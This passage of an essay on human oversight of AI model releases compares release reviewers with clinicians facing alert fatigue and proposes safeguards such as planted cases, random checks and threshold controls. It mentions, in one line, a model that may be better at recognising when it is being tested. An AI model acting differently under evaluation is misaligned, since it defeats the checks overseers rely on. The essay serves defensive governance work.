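This is a real advantage, but a log shows only that somebody entered a decision. Bainbridge describes a traditional method of keeping plant operators alert by having them write down instrument readings, but warns that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." To find out whether reviewers were thinking, an auditor has to judge some of the same evidence again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among known remedies and recommends auditing a sample of the cases where people agreed with the AI. For an evidence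 tool, the sample would also have to include unflagged items, where the reviewer agreed by doing nothing.

The premise that AI developers would treat cleared flags as proof of oversight is a prediction. It is plausible given the UK audit firms that measured their tools mainly by counting users, and the government agencies Green describes, which promoted algorithms as more accurate than people and then answered criticism by saying that people could override them. But a company's managers choose what to count, so a developer could make this premise false more easily than the others.

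If clearing flags counts as human oversight, the reviewer is exposed to blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term comes from the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the person is harmed and the system's reputation is protected.

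Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Two days before the accident, workers had left valves closed after a routine test, and no indicator in the control room showed it. On the day of the accident, another valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but argues that blaming them obscured the roles of the designers, the managers and the regulator.

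The closed valves resemble the browser in the earlier example, which nobody had linked to any evidence. If that browser later helped someone cause harm, the log would show which reviewer cleared all the flags for that release. It might not show which engineer entered the browser without links, or which manager allowed two hours for the review.

Green describes the same shift of blame in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A reviewer who had the time and authority to investigate but answered the flag without doing so deserves some of the blame. But if a company names a responsible person without providing the five conditions, that person is mostly there to take the blame.

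A narrower argument withstands these objections. A tool undermines oversight if reviewers stop looking for problems it can't detect and managers take the closed flags as proof that reviewers checked for those problems.

### Two developers who make the same decisions

Suppose two developers use the same tool. Each makes 30 changes to its model in a year, its reviewers approve all of them, and all turn out to be safe. The two logs are identical, but a reviewer's refusal would have stopped a release at the first developer, while the second would have filed the objection and released on schedule.

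Sterz and colleagues would say that the second developer's reviewers had only a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that isn't connected to anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two relevant tests. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human's reasons. Tracing requires that someone can trace that behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. The reviewers' reasons made no difference to any release, so the second developer's process fails both tests even though every decision was correct.

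The two developers could have the same outcomes even though their risks differed. Suppose that one change in 50 is dangerous and that the reviewers at both companies recognise 80% of dangerous changes. In an average year, the first developer would release 0.12 dangerous changes and the second 0.6, five times as many. Yet the chance that none of a year's 30 changes is dangerous is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so in more than half of all years the difference in risk would not be visible in the companies' results.

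Written rules are only modest evidence that someone has the power to refuse, because a company may never let anyone use that power. A refusal that delayed a release is much better evidence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had often asked for more information before a final review.

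However, that committee is separate from the reviewer who reads the test reports, and OpenAI's 2025 framework also separated the staff who advise from the leaders who decide. This division can work, but only if the people with authority receive the relevant information. If all they see of a reviewer's week of work is "43 flags, all cleared", they can't tell whether anyone looked for problems the tool didn't flag. Between them, people at the company could then meet every condition for oversight, although no single person or group met them all.

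### Clinicians, auditors and release reviewers

Working conditions determine how much of the evidence from hospitals and auditing applies to release reviewers. In this table, the clinicians' alert numbers come from the New York study by Ancker and colleagues, and the release reviewers' numbers come from the earlier invented examples, with two reviewers sharing the flags. The last column is entirely inference.

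| | Clinicians | Auditors | Model-release reviewers | Is the problem better or worse at an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per person | About 1,000 drug alerts and 4,200 reminders a year | Sometimes thousands from one client's records | About 650 a year | Better |
| Time per flag | Very little, with a patient waiting | Minutes, though auditors can group or sample flags | Half an hour, or under three minutes if the company allows only two hours per change | Better, if the company protects the time |
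| Feedback on errors | Weak, because most patients come to no recorded harm | Slow, through later inspections of some audits | Weak, unless someone repeats the test | Worse, but easier to fix |
| Commercial pressure | Mostly pressure to treat more patients | The client pays the firm, but a regulator inspects its work | The reviewer's employer profits from the release | Worse |
| Reversibility | A doctor can stop a drug, but the harm may last | A firm can correct an opinion, but investors may already have lost money | A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but can't recall downloaded weights | Better for hosted models, worse for downloadable ones |

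The time automation saves is its easiest advantage to lose. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That may be true, because software can run many tests faster than people can. But a company can use the saved time to examine difficult evidence or to release sooner, and competition favours releasing sooner. Even so, OpenAI has since delayed some releases for safety reasons.

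A developer could give its reviewers much better feedback than a hospital can give its doctors. After a reviewer dismisses a flag on a red-team test, the developer can rerun the test and compare the results, whereas a doctor who overrides a warning can't treat the same patient again under the same conditions to find out whether the warning was right. If the new results are much worse, the reviewer learns about the mistake within days, before anyone has come to harm. This works best for tests that are easy to repeat. A reviewer who wrongly keeps relying on the results of a slow trial with novice users may never find out.

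Commercial pressure is probably the most serious disadvantage, because AI developers mostly review their own products. A disaster would also hurt the developer, so it has a reason to be careful. But the cost of a delay is certain and immediate, while the harm from stale evidence may never happen, so a tired reviewer has a strong reason to clear a doubtful flag. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions, but acknowledges that design may not stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

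A doctor's wrong override usually affects one patient, whereas a model can reach millions of people on the day of its release. A developer that hosts the model can restore the previous version once it discovers the problem. But nobody can withdraw copies of published weights, so if the developer plans to publish them, its reviewers have to find the stale evidence before the release.

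## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Developers can restrict what an evidence tool may do on its own and regularly check that the tool and its reviewers still catch stale evidence. Hospitals have tried several of these safeguards on their alerts, but Alruwaili and colleagues point out that no randomised trial across several hospitals has tested ranked alerts, required reasons or automatic suppression of alerts with harm to patients as the main outcome. Most of the numbers below therefore measure what people clicked, ordered or prescribed.

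### Withdrawing and restoring evidence

One safeguard is to let the tool withdraw an evidence item but allow only a named person to restore it. Withdrawing a valid test by mistake delays the developer, but if the tool restores a stale test by mistake, nobody may look at it again before the release. The person who restores an item should attach a new result or explain in writing why the change that prompted the withdrawal doesn't matter, and should not be responsible for the release date.

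Withdrawal resembles a "hard stop", a hospital alert that a doctor can't simply click away. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a nearly hard stop for doctors who prescribed the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Doctors responded as the researchers wanted to 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But a review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, although none was harmed.

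Blocking can therefore change behaviour much more than warning does, but false blocks are disruptive. The noisy tool from the earlier example would withdraw 43 items after each change, about 39 of them wrongly. If every withdrawal took the model offline, the company would soon tell someone to restore each item without reviewing it. Srivastava's scheme avoids this by barring a doubtful item from new decisions while leaving the existing permission in force until a deadline. That deadline would have to be short for claims about the worst harms.

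The rule also fails if the named person changes jobs and nobody takes over. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that it was unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for an alert once it was in use. A developer could name a deputy for each item and keep a departing employee's account open until someone has accepted their items.

### Dates on which evidence lapses

A backstop date is when someone must review an evidence item even if no change has triggered a review. This can catch evidence that new research or new users have made stale. An item that nobody reviews in time stops counting, because otherwise the date would only be a reminder.

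A six-month limit ensures that a missed invalidation lasts at most six months, or three on average if items go stale at random times. With a release every 12 days, three months covers seven or eight releases. For 200 items at half an hour each, six-monthly reviews take 200 hours a year, not counting any retesting. A three-month limit would halve the delay but double the hours. Under the six-month limit, staggering the review dates would give reviewers about eight items a week instead of 200 on one day.

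This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise stale evidence, as does the audit firm that limits certifications to three years. There seems to be no trial of how often they do, and a hurried reviewer can renew an expiry date as easily as dismiss a flag. Reviewers also have to check the right thing. A reviewer who asked only whether the hospital's broken thyroid reminder was still appearing would have approved it, because some doctors still received it.

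### Rerunning cheap tests

A developer that automatically reruns tests requiring little effort and reserves people for high-stakes claims needs a way to decide which claims need a person. In the framework proposed by Abeywickrama and colleagues, each claim is labelled with an estimate of the effort needed to renew its evidence. After a change, the developer ranks the doubtful claims by effort and importance to safety, and each gets a plan for a proof, a simulation or a review by a person.

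Nobody has measured how well this sorting works, since most of the framework has not been built yet. Even in the finished part, the software automatically updates the safety argument for only one of the two methods that check the inspection robot's design. Engineers still link the other method's results by hand.

A test that is easy to run can also support a high-stakes claim. For example, an automated red-team test might run overnight and be the main support for a claim about biological weapons. Software can rerun the test, but a person still needs to judge whether a pass means what it used to, especially if the new model is better at recognising when it is being tested.

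Tests that are easy to run also tempt developers to try again after a failure. If a model has a 20% chance of passing on any one run, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five. The developer should decide in advance how many runs count, and the tool should keep every result, including failures.

### Ranking flags by severity

Reviewers with 43 flags need to know which to open first. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two teaching hospitals whose software used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Over a year, doctors there accepted 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

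The first hospital used hard stops for its most severe alerts, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks. Moderately severe alerts are a fairer comparison, and the rates for those also differed, at 29% against 10%. But the two hospitals may have differed in other ways that affected how doctors responded.

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides stronger evidence. The units began, in random order, using alerts that covered only the drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Patients then received these combinations 12% less often, after adjustment for differences between patients and units. Only five of the units had used drug-interaction alerts before, so part of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts rather than from restricting them to high-risk combinations.

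Labeling an alert as severe doesn't guarantee that people will pay attention to it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts classed as "very severe".

Hiding lower-ranked alerts altogether can also do more harm than it seems to. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that stopped displaying intermediate-severity interaction alerts. The figures below cover the five months before and the five months after the change, and include only orders that triggered a single alert.

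| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Alerts that staff accepted | 398 | 175 |
| Share accepted | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but staff acted on 223 fewer alerts, a drop of more than half. Nobody knows whether that drop mattered, because the study didn't measure harm to patients. The hospital had also hoped that staff would pay more attention to its other alerts, but acceptance of duplicate-drug warnings stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

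Someone also has to rank the flags. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no clear consensus on how many severity classes to use or what to call them. The experts it consulted thought that severity depends on the patient, and the company selling the list of interactions knows nothing about the patient. An AI developer is better placed because it can rank each flag by the claim it affects and by how much other evidence supports that claim. A flag on the only trial behind a claim about biological weapons would then come first, even if the tool rated the flag as probably false.

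### Reasons for overrides

Asking for a reason makes it slightly harder to dismiss a flag and leaves something for a colleague to check. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, tested this in 60 American primary care practices. All the clinicians received a short course on unnecessary care. In half the practices, clinicians who ordered a doubtful test also saw an alert about its possible harms. Those who went ahead were asked for a reason, which appeared in the patient's chart. If they left the box empty, the chart read "No justification given".

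After 18 months, the annual rate of prostate cancer blood tests in men over 75 at the practices with alerts was 8.7 per 100 patients lower than it would have been if it had followed the trend at the comparison practices. For urine tests without a specific reason, the difference was 5.5 per 100. Most of the difference in blood tests came from a rise in testing at the comparison practices, while testing barely changed at the practices with alerts. A third alert, about treating diabetes too aggressively, didn't ask for a reason and had a much smaller effect of 1.4 per 100. This fits the idea that asking for a reason matters, though a long-term treatment may also be harder to change than a single test.

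The trial can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of the warnings. A urine test also counted as unnecessary if the record contained no relevant diagnosis, so some clinicians may have recorded more diagnoses instead of ordering fewer tests. Requiring developers to give reasons could similarly improve their paperwork without improving their decisions.

An earlier trial with 248 clinicians separately tested requiring them to justify antibiotics in the patient's record. Practices with this requirement reduced inappropriate prescriptions by about seven percentage points more than the control practices did. But in the 12 months after the prompts stopped, inappropriate prescribing in this group rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while it fell slightly in the control group, according to Hedt and Gersema's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*. HealthDay's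 *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that in the 60 practices, the reduction in urine tests lasted but the reduction in prostate tests didn't.

Requiring people to give a reason for an override fails as a safeguard when the software accepts any entry. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals where doctors had to choose a reason from a menu. They chose "physician approved override" for 43.4% and "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7%, so about four in five entries explained nothing. Of the 13,461 typed comments, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC".

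A decision can be right even when the recorded reason for it is uninformative. Two pharmacists judged 79.5% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. However, they judged only 16 of 37 overrides of new drug allergy alerts appropriate, and a reviewer couldn't tell from a log full of "physician approved override" that those deserve a closer look.

Some reasons for overriding an alert are promises to act later. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the American primary care study covered earlier, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", given for 43.9% of the overrides examined. An evidence tool could turn such a promise into a task with a date. Typed comments can also reveal faults in an alert. Samal and colleagues found that doctors in the kidney disease trial used them to explain that a patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another doctor was responsible.

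For safety evidence, a useful reason would name a fact that someone else can check, such as "the network settings show that browsing was off during this trial". Writing one takes a few minutes, so requiring it for all 43 flags would probably lead to more nonsense reasons. A developer could require it only for flags on its most serious claims and have a colleague read a sample of the reasons.

### Repairing or retiring bad rules

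A few faulty rules often cause many of the unnecessary alerts. Al Wahsh and colleagues reviewed about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One, which told doctors to verify the drugs a patient took before admission, appeared about 303,000 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the drug list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

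An evidence tool could easily have the same fault, such as flagging tests that the developer had already scheduled to run again. Fixing that one rule might remove more false flags than months of work on the tool's accuracy. Finding such rules needn't take long. Mayo's existing panel of more than 30 experts reviewed the most overridden alerts in one session.

The alert about isolation precautions misfired after the mask policy changed, and the team recommended a silent version that only infection control staff would see. The study gives no override figures from after any repair, so it shows where to look for problems but not how much fixing them helps. About half of the interruptions came from alerts with a regulatory or compliance purpose, which may be hard to remove even if everyone ignores them. AI developers could end up with similar flags as new safety laws take effect.

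Retiring a rule is riskier than repairing it. If a rule has raised 30 flags and all were false, up to 9.5% of its future flags could still be correct, at 95% confidence, by the formula for failure-free trials. That risk may be acceptable for a minor claim but not for one about mass casualties. Before retiring a rule, the developer should also check whether another rule would catch the same problem.

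### Monitoring how often each rule fires

When a rule breaks, the number of flags it raises usually changes. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) looked for such changes in five years of records on 226 alert rules at an Oregon hospital. An expert plotted each rule's history and picked out 21 rules with odd patterns. The team confirmed four of these as faults, cleared eight and couldn't classify nine. Neither the users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four faults.

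One rule made sure that doctors ordered a blood thinner through the proper form. Its alerts fell from 60–100 a month to fewer than ten after the pharmacy updated its list of drugs. Another rule reminded staff to record the height of cancer patients, which doctors need to calculate doses. Its alerts stopped completely because the rule applied to a department that no longer existed in the software.

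The team also tried control charts, which compare each new count with a rule's normal range. The charts worked for the 154 rules with a stable enough history and raised an alarm for 62 of them, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had picked. The study's reported sensitivity of 95% therefore measures agreement with the expert, not the share of real faults found. The charts caught three of the four confirmed faults. Kassakian and colleagues treated the other 44 alarms as false, without investigating them, because the expert had seen nothing odd.

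The same charts could detect the partial failure in the earlier example, in which the noisy tool lost its links to a fifth of the evidence and fell from 43 flags per change to about 34. For simple counts, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, here 6.6. An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound only below 23 flags, so it would probably miss this failure. Another common test raises an alarm after eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. That would take at least eight changes, or about three months at one change every 12 days.

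A separate chart for each fifth of the evidence would reveal the lost links much sooner. Each fifth would average 8.6 flags per change, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A third test sounds an alarm when two of three successive counts are more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side of it. The fifth with the lost links would raise no flags, so the alarm would come after two changes, or about 24 days. In practice, retraining triggers many more flags than renaming a filter, so the developer would have to compare similar kinds of change.

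Once monitoring is running, it takes little work beyond handling false alarms. But it can't detect rules that were wrong from the start or rules that are missing. In the earlier example, no monitoring chart would have shown the missing link between web browsing and the three tests.

### Planted cases

Airports test their X-ray screeners with software that inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. This gives screeners regular feedback on detecting something they might otherwise never see at work.

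An AI developer could test its tool by adding a dummy evidence item linked to the misuse filter, recording a dummy change to the filter and checking that a flag appears. A hospital discovered that its thyroid reminder was broken through a similar test, when no reminder appeared for several test patients. To test reviewers, the developer could plant a realistic stale item among the real ones and tell them immediately if they dismissed the flag.

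If reviewers catch all of 20 planted items, the developer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 14% of items like those. Planting 20 items over five changes would also raise the share of the noisy tool's flags that are correct from 9% to about 16%. If reviewers acted on flags as often as flags were right, they would catch three of the 19 real ones instead of two, which is still poor.

People can plant only the faults they have thought of, so catching every planted fault doesn't show that an unrecorded assumption would be caught. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, and someone has to make sure that none of them ends up supporting a real claim. Airport screening is only loosely comparable, because a screener decides in seconds whereas a safety reviewer may need half an hour.

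### Random checks of unflagged changes

Reviewers can look for faults that nobody anticipated by picking unflagged items at random and judging them without using the tool. The sample should include changes that triggered no flags at all, such as the addition of a web browser, though it can't include changes that nobody recorded.

If reviewers check 60 random unflagged items and find none stale, the true stale rate could still be almost 5% (the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049). At that rate, the noisy tool's 785 unflagged checks would include more than 30 stale items, although the example contained only 20 in total. A clean sample of 60 therefore rules out a very high stale rate but provides little evidence that the tool is good.

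The table shows the effect of using larger samples. The last column gives the chance of finding at least one stale item if the tool has broken completely, in which case 2% of unflagged items are stale.

| Random checks | Hours at 30 minutes each | Highest stale rate consistent with a clean sample (95% confidence) | Chance of detecting a complete breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 13.9% | 33% |
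| 60 | 30 | 4.9% | 70% |
| 149 | 75 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 150 | 1.0% | 99.8% |

Charting the number of items a tool flags would show almost immediately that the tool has stopped working, and takes less work than sampling. However, sampling can find kinds of failure that leave the number of flags unchanged. When a sample turns up a stale item, the reason the tool missed it may be more useful than the estimated rate of misses, because one missing link can affect many items.

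The figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every stale item they check. If they recognise only 80%, finding no stale items in a sample of 60 is consistent with a stale rate of about 6%. Reviewers may miss more stale items if they know the tool has cleared them, so the developer could mix flagged and unflagged items without telling reviewers which are which.

### Control of thresholds and logs

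All of these safeguards are easy to weaken by changing a setting. A release team that is tired of false flags can raise the threshold for flagging, and the number of flags will fall whether or not the evidence has improved. Loosening a threshold should therefore require approval from someone who isn't responsible for the release date, though anyone should be able to tighten one.

The Baltimore hospital handled its change in roughly this way. One team proposed hiding the intermediate alerts, a separate committee approved the proposal, and researchers compared the results before and after. A developer could go further and replay past changes under the proposed threshold before adopting it. For the four updates in the earlier table, a replay would have shown that raising the compute threshold from 0.015% to 0.5% removes the flag on the update that made the model refuse less often.

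This rule also has a drawback. If thresholds are easy to tighten and hard to loosen, false flags will build up over the years, so the developer needs to review regularly which thresholds to loosen.

Who reads the override log also matters. Reviewers may feel pressure to dismiss flags if only the release manager reads it, and may enter meaningless reasons such as "CCCC" if nobody does. The antibiotics trial also tested monthly emails that compared each clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers. The emails significantly reduced inappropriate prescribing, and Hedt and Gersema report that its rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% in the year after they stopped.

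Those emails worked with a measure where lower was clearly better. A lower override rate isn't necessarily better, since the perfect reviewer in the earlier example had a rate of 91%. Ranking reviewers by override rate would encourage them to order pointless tests. A developer could instead compare how many planted items each reviewer caught.

A second person could also review the dismissed flags. At the hospital with 38,409 very severe alerts, pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about one in 40 reviewed overrides led to a changed decision. If the same proportion held for the noisy tool, which raises about 39 false flags per change, a second reviewer would correct roughly one dismissal per change. Whether that justifies the effort depends on which claim the dismissed flag concerned.

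The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could test these arrangements from outside, provided the developer keeps the necessary records. An auditor would need:

- every model change, including those that raised no flags;
- dated copies of the trace links, rules and thresholds, with the name of whoever altered them;
- every withdrawal, restoration, override and extended backstop date, with the reasons;
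- the results of planted cases and random checks, including the failures;
- the underlying test reports, so that the auditor can judge some of the evidence again.

Providing all this is expensive, and some of the test reports will contain dangerous details that few outsiders should see. The auditor should also draw the random sample personally, because a developer that chooses the items can pick ones its staff recently reviewed.
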